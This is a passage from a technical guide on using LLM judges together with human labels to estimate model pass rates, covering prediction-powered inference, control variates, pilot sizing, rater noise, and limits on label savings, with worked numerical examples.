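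The same idea applies to regression coefficients, which a tester could use to see how the human pass rate changes with question length. The true coefficients are the values that make the average gradient of the prediction error zero, and PPI estimates that average from both sets of items. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that the theory for these broader targets still rests on reducing the variance of an average. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes PPI's variance reduction as a direct instance of the control-variate principle.

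The other contribution was a theory of confidence intervals that assumes nothing about how the model makes its predictions, which may be arbitrarily bad. The theory does require that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population and that the model be independent of the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues give one set of intervals that is valid for large samples and another that is valid at any sample size.

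### PPI++ and the tuning of the coefficient

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses two weaknesses in the original method, PPI. One was that building an interval for a logistic regression coefficient required testing every candidate value on a grid, which is computationally impractical with more than two or three coefficients. PPI++ instead computes a single best estimate and puts error bars around it.

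The other weakness was the fixed coefficient, which could make the intervals wider than those from human labels alone. PPI++ instead chooses λ from the data, a step called *power tuning*. For an average, its formula for the best λ is the one in step 3 above. The resulting estimate is a weighted average of the PPI and human-only estimates, which for the chatbot is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.718.

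For medians and regressions, λ may have to stay between 0 and 1 to keep the computation tractable. Averages don't require this limit, and software that raises a negative λ to zero discards useful information from the automated evaluator.

A simulation in the PPI++ paper shows how much the tuning matters. The human scores followed a normal distribution with variance 1, and the "judge" reported the human score plus random noise. There were 10,000 unlabelled items. Tuned PPI was essentially never worse than either the human-only estimate or plain PPI, and at the middle noise level it was clearly better than both. The variance formulas explain why. With a very large unlabelled sample, the variances relative to human labels alone are these:

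| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | ρ² | Best λ | Variance with λ = 1 | Variance with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

At the middle noise level, plain PPI is no more precise than human labels alone, although using the judge could have halved the number of labels needed. At the highest noise level, plain PPI quadruples the variance, so 400 labels would give only as much precision as 100 labels without the judge.

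### When plain PPI is worse than human labels alone

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, derive the condition under which PPI with λ = 1 does worse than the human-only estimate. When the labelled share is small, the condition is that Var(F) is greater than 2 Cov(Y, F). For any labelled share, the condition is that the best λ is below one half, the same limit as for the difference estimator.

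This is quick to check for a pass/fail judge, because β is the human pass rate among answers the judge passed minus the human pass rate among answers it failed. In the example, the difference is 62.5 points, so plain PPI helps. With this pool, plain PPI would start to do harm if the difference fell below about 52 points.

That can happen without any change in the judge. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, grades a stronger chatbot that people pass 90% of the time. In a typical sample of 400 answers, the results would be:

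| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human passes** | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| **Human fails** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 336 | 64 | 400 |

The judge now agrees with people on 88% of answers, up from 84%. But people passed 96% of the answers it passed and 56% of those it failed, a gap of only 40 points. With 400 human labels alone, the standard error is 0.0150. Plain PPI with 9,600 unlabelled answers raises it to 0.0175, about what 295 human labels alone would give. The best coefficient, 0.386, lowers it to 0.0131, about what 520 would give.

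Plain PPI remains unbiased in all these cases, so the problem shows up only in the standard error, which is worth comparing with the standard error from human labels alone. Tuning λ has almost no downside with a few hundred labels, so there is little reason to leave it at 1. However, the claim that PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone is a large-sample result, and Mani and colleagues show that it can fail when the tester estimates λ from few labels.

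### The doubly robust estimator

Statisticians who work on missing data arrived at nearly the same formula. They would treat the 9,600 unlabelled answers as items with missing human scores. Their standard tool, the *augmented inverse-propensity weighted* (AIPW) estimator, predicts a score for every item, then corrects the total using the items with known scores, each weighted by the inverse of its probability of being labelled.

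In the example, the probability of being labelled is 400/10,000, so each labelled answer stands for 25 answers in the pool. The judge passed 7,488 answers in the pool. On the labelled sample it wrongly passed 36 and wrongly failed 28, a net excess of 8 passes. Multiplying by 25 gives an estimated 200 excess passes in the whole pool. The AIPW estimate is therefore (7,488 − 200)/10,000 = 0.7288.

This is the pool form of the estimator with β fixed at 1. The PPI++ paper notes that it corresponds to λ = 1/(1 + n/N), which is 0.96 here. The standard error is 0.0201, slightly below plain PPI's but well above the tuned estimator's.

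Statisticians call AIPW *doubly robust* because its estimate converges on the truth if either the predictions of the missing scores or the labelling probabilities are right. A tester who draws the labelled sample at random knows the labelling probabilities exactly, so errors of any kind in the judge's scores don't bias the estimate. Song and colleagues caution that plain PPI is not doubly robust in the usual sense. It treats every item as equally likely to be labelled, so the estimate could be biased if some kinds of answer were more likely to be labelled than others, and correcting that bias requires weights.

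The AIPW view also suggests recalibrating the judge's scores before using them. The ideal prediction of a missing human score is the average human score among similar items. For the chatbot, we replace each "pass" from the judge with 0.875 and each "fail" with 0.25, the human pass rates in the two groups. The new scores have an average error of zero on the labelled sample, so they need no further correction. Their average over the pool is the post-stratified estimate, 0.718, so AIPW with recalibrated verdicts gives the tuned control variate estimate.

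*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this view to compare methods. Plain PPI uses the judge's score as its prediction of the human score, while PPI++ first multiplies the judge's score by a constant, λ. The most efficient method predicts the average human score at each level of the judge's score. With pass/fail verdicts, there are only two such averages and a straight line fits both exactly, so in large samples PPI++ with the best λ is as efficient as any method of this kind.

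Ratings on a longer scale leave more room to improve on a straight-line fit. If people find outputs that the judge scored 1, 2 or 3 equally bad, and see a difference only at 4 and 5, a straight line fits poorly. *Predictions as Surrogates* instead fits a flexible machine-learning model to the human scores. In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler stratified estimate for judges whose scores relate non-linearly to human ones. They found it especially useful with a few hundred labels.

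### One estimator, many names

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) matches the PPI formulas line by line with those of survey sampling. PPI for an average is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians described in 1976, and PPI++ is their *generalised regression estimator*, or GREG. The original PPI paper acknowledges the match with the difference estimator under related work. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) treats AIPW and several other weighting estimators as special cases of one general control variate estimator.

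| Field | Coefficient fixed at 1 | Coefficient chosen from the data | What serves as the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | Approximate control variate | A cheaper simulation |
| Survey sampling | Difference estimator | Generalised regression estimator (GREG) | Predictions from census or register data |
| Missing data and causal inference | AIPW | AIPW with recalibrated predictions | Predicted outcomes |
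| Machine learning | PPI | PPI++ | A model's predictions |
| Language-model evaluation | – | Control variates evaluation | A metric, reward model or LLM judge |
| Online experiments | – | CUPED | Users' behaviour before the experiment |

CUPED is a similar method, but it has no unlabelled sample. Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Augmentation to Decomposition* that it uses data from before an experiment to reduce the noise in the experiment's results, and that large online platforms have adopted it widely. Random assignment makes the expected difference between the groups' earlier behaviour zero, and CUPED uses this known value in place of the judge's pool average.

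Fields that share these formulas can attach different standard errors to the estimate. Mozer explains that survey statisticians usually treat the pool as the whole population of interest, while PPI treats it as a sample from a larger one. If the chatbot's tester cared only about these 10,000 answers, the judge's average over them would be a known number. The estimate would still be 0.718, but its standard error would be 0.0177 instead of 0.0183. The human-only standard error for these 10,000 answers is 0.0225, so the judge would remove the full 37.5% of the variance. The standard errors of 0.0177 and 0.0183 are close because people labelled only 4% of the pool, and they would be much further apart if people had labelled half of it.

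## Checking in a pilot how many labels will be saved

The number of human labels the judge saves depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores. Estimating ρ² requires some human labels, and a pilot of 50 or 100 gives a first estimate before the tester commits the rest of the budget.

### Running the pilot

1. Draw the pilot answers at random from the pool of the system being tested. Have people score them under the rules of the full study, with the same instructions and the same number of raters per answer.
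2. Run the judge on the same answers and compute ρ² from the two sets of scores.
3. Read off the saving from the table below, which assumes a very large pool.

If the tester doesn't change the judge after the pilot, the pilot labels count towards the full study, so the pilot needs no extra labels. Labels used to improve the judge's prompt no longer count. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compares even informal tweaking of this kind to p-hacking and recommends a separate set of labels for it. *Metric Match* (2026) proposes using several judge models to help choose the pilot items, so that the tester can estimate more accurately how judge and human scores are related on a small budget. But items chosen this way are not a random sample, so the tester can't simply add their labels to those used for the final estimate.

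The table shows the predicted saving for a range of pilot correlations, along with the savings that would be plausible (a 95% interval) given the size of the pilot:

| Correlation in the pilot | Labels saved (ρ²) | Multiplier, 1/(1 − ρ²) | Plausible saving, 50 pilot labels | Plausible saving, 100 pilot labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9% | 1.1 | 0–28% | 1–22% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 1.2 | 2–37% | 5–31% |
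| 0.50 | 25% | 1.3 | 7–47% | 11–40% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 1.6 | 15–57% | 21–51% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 2.0 | 27–67% | 34–62% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 2.8 | 45–78% | 51–74% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 5.3 | 69–89% | 73–87% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10.3 | 83–94% | 86–93% |

Savings start slowly, and the judge has to reach a correlation of about 0.71 before it saves half of the labels.

The ranges come from Fisher's transformation. This method takes the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the correlation (atanh in most software), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(m − 3), where m is the number of pilot labels, then transforms both ends back and squares them. It assumes that the scores are roughly normal, and pass/fail verdicts can be considerably less informative. For the chatbot, whose judge saves 37.5% of the labels, the range is about 10% to 64% with 50 labels, 17% to 57% with 100, and still 27% to 48% with all 400.

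### From ρ² to a number of labels

Suppose that human labels alone would need a sample of n* to reach the precision the tester wants. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many labels will do when a judge has scored the whole pool of M answers. Setting the variance of the corrected estimate equal to Var(Y)/n* gives

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/M).

For the chatbot, a standard error of 0.01 would take 2,100 labels without the judge and 1,425 with it, given ρ² = 0.375 and a pool of 10,000. A larger pool would reduce the 1,425, but never below 2,100 × (1 − 0.375), or about 1,313.

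A small or unrepresentative pilot can lead the tester to overestimate ρ² and collect too few labels. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. At 0.17, the bottom of the range from 100 pilot labels, the tester would need about 1,810 labels for the chatbot. Overestimating ρ² has fairly mild consequences, though. If the tester collected 1,425 labels and ρ² turned out to be 0.17, the estimate would still be unbiased, and its standard error would be 0.0112 instead of 0.01.

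Arawjo ran simulations with 1,000 judge-scored items and recommends using a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4. At that level, the judge multiplied the value of the labels by 1.57 on average and by 1.36 in the least favourable conditions. At 0.2 the least favourable figure was 1.06, and below that Arawjo would drop the judge. Kim argues that even a modest ρ² reduces the number of human reviews. Both can be right, because whether a judge is worth using depends on the size of the study and the price of a label. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, paid about $1.50 for each expert's score of one answer. At that price, a judge with a ρ² of only 0.1 would still save the chatbot's tester about 170 of the 2,100 labels, worth about $250, and scoring the whole pool with the judge could cost as little as $4. With 40 labels in total, the same judge would in theory save three or four, and noise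 in the estimated coefficient would cancel part of that saving.

### Why the correlation must come from one system

Published validations of judges often report a different correlation, the one between average human scores and average judge scores across several systems. Chaganty and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, a metric that measures word overlap with a reference answer, did well by this measure for question-answering systems. But its correlation with human judgement across the individual answers of one of those systems was only 0.31, which would save less than 10% of the labels.

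The two figures differ because averaging over many answers cancels most of the metric's item-by-item errors, leaving mainly the differences between systems. For a control variate, the judge's scores have to show whether the labelled answers happen to be better or worse than the same system's other answers. A judge can rank ten systems perfectly and still be nearly useless for this. In LexRubric, the judge and the legal experts ranked systems very consistently but agreed on only 79% of individual items. Correlations across systems are also hard to estimate because there are usually few systems. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports correlations as high as 0.67 across five models, none of them statistically significant.

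Mixing several systems in one pilot causes a subtler version of the same problem. The judge from the running example passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. If it grades a weak chatbot with a true pass rate of 20% and a strong one with 90%, ρ² is about 0.24 within each chatbot but 0.38 in a pilot with equal numbers of answers from both. The extra correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two chatbots' pass rates, so it won't save any labels when the tester estimates either rate.

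Mixing tasks can have the same effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the average scores of 12 people and six language models on items from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, agreement was 0.85 for all the items together but only 0.52 to 0.58 on the benchmarks for open-ended answers, summaries and truthfulness. (Their measure also penalises constant offsets, which do no harm to a control variate, so these are not exactly values of ρ.)

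A pilot can also mislead if its outputs come from a different source than the one being evaluated. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, found that judge and human scores for the correctness of the result had a correlation of 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by language models. Those correlations correspond to saving 58% and 38% of the labels, respectively.

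### Disagreement among human raters

A low ρ² can result from disagreement among human raters rather than from a poor judge, because no judge can predict which rater an answer will get.

Chaganty and colleagues separate the two causes. Let f be the average rating an answer would get from an unlimited number of raters. The variance of f between answers is σ_f², and the variance between ratings of the same answer, averaged over answers, is σ_a². The variance of a single human rating is then σ_f² + σ_a².

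The judge's score can be correlated with f but not with the random deviation. If its correlation with f is ρ_f, the best control variate removes ρ_f²σ_f² and leaves (1 − ρ_f²)σ_f² + σ_a². Dividing the original variance by what is left, and writing γ for σ_a²/σ_f², gives the multiplier, which Chaganty and colleagues call the *data efficiency*:

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ_f² + γ).

When γ = 0, the multiplier is the usual 1/(1 − ρ²). With any rater noise, the multiplier cannot exceed (1 + γ)/γ, even if the judge predicts the average human opinion perfectly. If ratings of the same answer vary as much as average ratings vary between answers, γ is 1 and the limit is 2.

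The tester can predict the saving without measuring γ. The squared correlation between the judge and single ratings, ρ², equals ρ_f²/(1 + γ), so putting it into 1/(1 − ρ²) gives the same multiplier. But the pilot must use as many raters per answer as the full study. Suppose γ is 1 and ρ_f² is 0.6. A pilot that averaged five ratings per answer would find a ρ² of 0.5, which implies a 50% saving, but the full study, with one rating per answer, would save only 30%.

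Averaging several ratings makes ρ² look better without making the ratings go further. If the tester can afford B ratings and collects k for each answer, the variance with the judge is about

[k(1 − ρ_f²)σ_f² + σ_a²]/B,

which is smallest when k is 1. Unless the study defines the human score as a panel's verdict, it is better to label more answers once than fewer answers several times.

Rater noise is large even among experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. 77% of the verdicts were passes, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. For pass/fail verdicts, σ_a² is half the rate at which two raters disagree, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177, which leaves 0.067 for real differences between cases, so γ, the ratio of noise to real differences, is about 1.6. A judge that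 perfectly predicted the average physician verdict on every case could therefore save at most 38% of single-physician labels.

Excluding unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly help. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving raters more context may therefore help, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

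Subjective judgements can be much noisier. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) asked people how safe places looked in photographs. Raters disagreed so much that no model could have a correlation above 0.37 with a single rating, which limits the saving in human labels to about 13%.

The formula assumes that the deviations are independent across answers. This assumption fails if one strict rater scores a large share of the sample. Chaganty and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control who rated which answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that allowing for raters' habits across items increases the budget a study needs. Spreading the answers over many raters reduces this problem.

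### The first trial in language evaluation

Chaganty and colleagues believed they were the first to apply control variates to language evaluation. They collected about 10,000 judgements from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some workers rated the language of news summaries from four systems on a three-point scale for fluency, lack of redundancy and overall quality. Others checked the answers of four question-answering systems against passages of text. An answer could be counted as correct if any passage supported it, or scored by the share of passages that supported it. The automated evaluators were standard word-overlap metrics and a metric that compared sentence vectors.

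Rater noise alone ruled out large savings on most of the questions:

| What people judged | Relative rater noise, γ | Highest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: fluency | 1.23 | 1.8 |
| Summary: overall quality | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Answer: correct by any passage | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Answer: average over passages | 0.91 | 2.1 |
| Summary: redundancy | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| Summary: amount of editing needed | 0.36 | 3.8 |

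The actual multipliers were about 1.08 to 1.15, which means a saving of 7–13% of the labels. The metrics were weak, particularly at identifying good answers. Answers that ROUGE-L scored above 0.5 were correct 94% of the time, but 71% of those below 0.5 were correct too. These correct answers often scored low because they used different words from the reference. For example, one system's correct definition of onomatopoeia scored 0.23.

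To see whether the metrics or the raters were the main obstacle, Chaganty and colleagues estimated the multiplier if either were perfect. It would be 1.42 to 1.69 with noiseless raters and the existing metrics, and 2.38 to 7.25 with the existing raters and a perfect metric. The second range is too optimistic, since its upper end is almost twice the highest limit in the table. They used the average of each item's two or three human ratings as a stand-in for a perfect metric, and that average included the rating it was supposed to predict.

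The last row of the table shows an attempt to reduce rater noise. Workers corrected each summary instead of rating its quality, and the experiment measured how much they changed. Relative rater noise fell from 1.00 to 0.36, and for one summarisation system the multiplier rose from 1.06 to 1.15.

However, the new question measures something else. A dull summary with no mistakes needs no editing, but readers may not think it is good. Chaganty and colleagues say that the tester must find a question that still captures what matters. Editing was also more expensive, at about $0.40 per summary against $0.15 for ratings. Relative to the true spread between summaries, the lower noise and the better multiplier together cut the number of labels by about 37%, which does not make up for a price 2.7 times as high.

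They also found cheaper changes to the labeling task that may be more useful. Requiring workers to edit the summaries made their ordinary ratings more consistent as well, and a three-point scale was less noisy than a five-point one. Asking workers to highlight the text supporting their verdict on an answer improved label quality at no extra cost.

### Raising the correlation

Language models are much better judges than the metrics of 2018, but a tester can often raise ρ² further. After any change to the judge, the tester needs to run a new pilot.

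A graded score can save more labels than a pass/fail verdict because it also shows how close the decision was. Suppose the chatbot's judge could divide the 288 answers it passed into 200 confident passes, of which people passed 190, and 88 doubtful ones, of which people passed 62. Using three groups (confident passes, doubtful passes and fails) instead of two would raise the saving from 37.5% to about 42%.

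Many language models can supply such a score because they assign a probability to each possible verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probability of "yes" and notes that a plain yes or no discards most of the information about which answers are better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average of the judge's probability distribution with its single most likely score. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the average was better at identifying the response people preferred. Asking the judge to reason before scoring a response usually made the average less accurate, apparently because following one line of reasoning narrowed the distribution. The judges were GPT-4o and three small models, so this last result may not hold for current reasoning models.

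Some services don't reveal these probabilities, so the tester has to ask for a numerical score. A finer scale is not necessarily better. In the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, agreement with people was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.81 from 0 to 10 and 0.84 from 0 to 100, and the best scale varied between benchmarks.

Averaging the scores of several judges cancels their individual errors but not the ones they share. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation r, the panel is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured r = 0.21 for ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel would be equivalent to fewer than five, however many judges it had. Errors overlapped even more among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different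 companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found almost no benefit from using more than five judges.

Choosing diverse judges helps more than choosing the most accurate ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with models that ranked 15th or lower. The new panels were more diverse and slightly more accurate, because the strong models they dropped had largely duplicated one another. The full panel of 32 recovered the spread of human opinion on each item only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

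The largest gain among these studies came from telling the judge what experts look for. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a structured rubric raised the judge's correlation with expert grades from 0.20 to 0.63, which increases the share of labels saved from 4% to 39%. This comparison somewhat overstates the rubric's benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt used without the rubric. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also found that examples and added context improved agreement with people, though the effect depended on the subject and the judge.

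Rewriting a rubric without consulting human labels is less promising. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model clarify the criteria on which five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another more, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. The model had resolved the ambiguities without information about how the experts interpreted the criteria.

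The tester can also drop the contested criteria. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) did this and raised agreement with human labels from 0.60 to 0.74 on one benchmark. But if the tester drops the same criteria from the human scoring, the target changes, as it did with the editing question.

Fine-tuning the judge on human votes can also help, as it did for Zhou and colleagues, but the tester could have used those labels for the estimate itself. Separately, a judge no better than the system it grades can at most about double the value of the human labels, however many answers it scores.

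## The limit when the judge is no better than the system it judges

Dorner and colleagues proved two theorems about pass/fail scores that limit how much a tester can gain from a better estimator or a judge with a higher agreement rate when a pilot finds a low ρ². The optimality theorem shows that no unbiased estimator working from the same scores has a lower variance than the control variate estimate with the best coefficient. The factor-two theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than the system's true pass rate. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

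### No better estimator from the same scores

The optimality theorem covers estimators that use only n pairs of human and judge scores and N further judge scores. The answers must be independent random draws, and the estimator must be unbiased whatever the true pass rate and the judge's error rates are.

The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have. With pass/fail scores there are three unknowns: θ, the share q₁ of good answers that the judge passes, and the share q₀ of bad answers that it fails. Dorner and colleagues used computer algebra to calculate how much information the data carry about these three, and found that the bound for θ equals the variance of the control variate estimate.

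A different choice of unknowns makes the reason easier to see. Take the judge's overall pass rate, the human pass rate among answers it passes, and the human pass rate among answers it fails. All M verdicts help to estimate the judge's pass rate, but only the n labelled answers help with the two human pass rates. The variance between the judge's two groups is ρ²Var(Y), and the variance within them is (1 − ρ²)Var(Y), so the lowest possible variance is

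(1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n + ρ²Var(Y)/M.

For the chatbot, this is 0.13125/400 + 0.07875/10,000 = 0.000336, exactly the variance of the tuned estimate.

An estimator can beat the bound by using more information or by accepting some bias. For instance, a tester could assume that the judge's error rates are the same as on last year's system and use those rates to correct the judge's pass rate for the new system, without any new labels. If the error rates had changed, the estimate would be biased.

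### Why the labels at most double in value

Dorner and colleagues had new frontier systems in mind, which may be better than any model available to grade them. On questions with two possible answers, the theorem's condition describes this case exactly, because the judge's agreement rate equals its accuracy. The judge compares the system's answer with its own, so its mark is right exactly when its own answer is right. With more options, the agreement rate is higher than the judge's accuracy, because a judge with the wrong answer can still correctly reject a different wrong answer.

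Comparing the two rates seems less natural for essays or chat, where grading and answering are different skills. But the condition can also be read in a way that fits every task. A judge that passed every answer would agree with people on a share θ of them, so the theorem applies to judges that agree with people no more often than that.

Suppose people pass 90 of a system's 100 answers. Under the theorem's condition, the judge makes at least 10 mistakes. These do the least harm if the judge fails all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones. The 80 answers it passes are then all good, and each of the 20 it fails is equally likely to be good or bad. A pass/fail score with even odds has variance 0.25, so the remaining variance is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge. The human labels therefore give the same precision as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 times as many labels would without the judge.

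The general argument also counts mistakes. Dorner and colleagues use calculus for pass/fail scores, but their proof for graded scores is close to this one. In each of the judge's two groups, the variance of the human score is at least half the share of the less common human verdict. If people mostly agree with the judge in both groups, these minority verdicts are the judge's mistakes, which make up at least 1 − θ of all answers. If people pass most answers in both groups, the minority verdicts are the bad answers, which make up exactly 1 − θ. Either way, the remaining variance is at least (1 − θ)/2. The original variance is θ(1 − θ), so the multiplier is at most 2θ. This bound is 1.4 for a system with a true pass rate of 70%, and it approaches 2 only as the pass rate approaches 100%.

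The requirement of at least 50% agreement excludes judges that contradict people more often than they agree with them. A judge that always gave the opposite verdict from people would have 0% agreement, but its correlation with their verdicts would be −1, so it would save every human label.

A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the same counting argument limits the multiplier to at most 2θ/ε. Dorner and colleagues prove the slightly looser limit 2/ε. A multiplier of ten would require a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the system.

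The result is much worse if the judge and the system share mistakes. Suppose the questions have two options and the system is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. Whenever the system is wrong, the judge makes the same mistake and marks the answer correct. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is then at most 1/9, so the multiplier is at most 1.125. With a judge that is 80% accurate, ρ² is at most about 0.01. The judge's raw scores are also misleading, since better systems get lower marks.

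### Why high agreement does not imply a saving

The chatbot's judge agrees with people on 336 of 400 answers, or 84%. Suppose another judge grades a better system, which people pass 90% of the time. It passes 85% of the good answers and fails 75% of the bad ones:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human passes** | 306 | 54 | 360 |
| **Human fails** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 316 | 84 | 400 |

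The agreement rate is again 336 out of 400, but the covariance is 0.765 − 0.90 × 0.79 = 0.054. So ρ² is 0.054²/(0.09 × 0.1659) = 0.195, about half the 0.375 of the running example. With 9,600 unlabelled answers, the 400 labels would be equivalent to 492 labels instead of 625.

Most of the judge's agreement with people comes from passing good answers, which takes no skill when 90% of the answers are good. A judge that passed every answer would agree with people 90% of the time but would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

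Even an unbiased judge can be useless. A judge that passed a random 90% of these answers would have no bias and would agree with people 82% of the time, but its verdicts would have zero correlation with their labels. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge can exist at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. The tester can't use the lack of bias, because confirming it takes as many labels as estimating the pass rate directly. High agreement doesn't guarantee a small bias either. In the running example, where the true pass rate is 70%, a judge with 84% agreement could overstate or understate the pass rate by up to 16 points.

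As an alternative, Dorner and colleagues propose *balanced agreement*, B = (q₁ + q₀)/2, the average of the judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones. A rubber stamp gets 0.5 however good the system is. Balanced agreement limits the saving on both sides:

4θ(1 − θ)(2B − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |2B − 1|.

Both examples have a balanced agreement of 0.80. The bounds on ρ² are 0.30 and 0.60 for the chatbot, and 0.13 and 0.60 for the better system. In both cases the actual value is nearer the lower bound, as it was in the experiments of Dorner and colleagues. If B is at least 0.5, ρ² also can't exceed the smaller of q₁ and q₀, so a judge that catches only 30% of bad answers saves at most 30% of the labels.

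For an exact figure, the tester also needs the judge's overall pass rate, π:

ρ² = (2B − 1)² × θ(1 − θ) / (π(1 − π)).

This is handy for predicting how a judge with known error rates will do on a new system, provided the error rates carry over. For the running example's judge, with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, it gives:

| System's true pass rate | Agreement rate | ρ² | Multiplier | Ceiling on the multiplier |
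|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.38 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 84% | 0.38 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 86% | 0.34 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 88% | 0.24 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.07 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

As the system's true pass rate rises from 70% to 98%, the agreement rate rises but the saving in human labels nearly disappears. At 98%, the best possible multiplier is about 2, while this judge's is 1.1.

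### Results on 2024 models

Dorner and colleagues measured the multiplier on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They used the answer key in place of human labels. The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and each marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The multiplier stayed below 2, often well below, except when the leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B.

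On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, GPT-4's verdicts multiplied the value of the experts' labels by less than 2 for all six systems, though they came close for some. The multiplier also stayed below 2 on TruthfulQA, another question-answering benchmark, even when the strongest model tested graded the weakest.

Dorner and colleagues also tried using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B, the judge, gave to the system's answer instead of a match or mismatch. This consistently raised the multiplier, but it remained below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was just above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5 points less accurate than the judge.

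### Stronger judges

These models are now obsolete, but better judges don't automatically save more labels, because the systems they grade have improved too. Published figures for newer judges allow a rough comparison, though some are correlations and others are *Cohen's κ*, the agreement rate rescaled so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. For pass/fail verdicts, a positive κ is never larger than ρ, so κ² is a conservative estimate of the saving. In simulations by Arawjo, a κ of about 0.6 corresponded to a ρ² of 0.4, and a κ of 0.43 to a ρ² of 0.2.

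*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, 36 of which had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, checked a DeepSeek judge against one author's labels on 504 responses. The last row of the table uses the HealthBench counts from Rao and Callison-Burch.

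| Judge | Published figure | Implied ρ² | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in *Judge's Verdict* | Correlation 0.874 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek, in *Damage Predicts Recovery* | κ = 0.83 | At least 0.69 | At least 3.2 |
| GPT-5-chat, in *Judge's Verdict* | Correlation 0.809 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| Median of 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* | Correlation 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, on HealthBench | 83 mistakes in 406 decisions | 0.35 | 1.5 |

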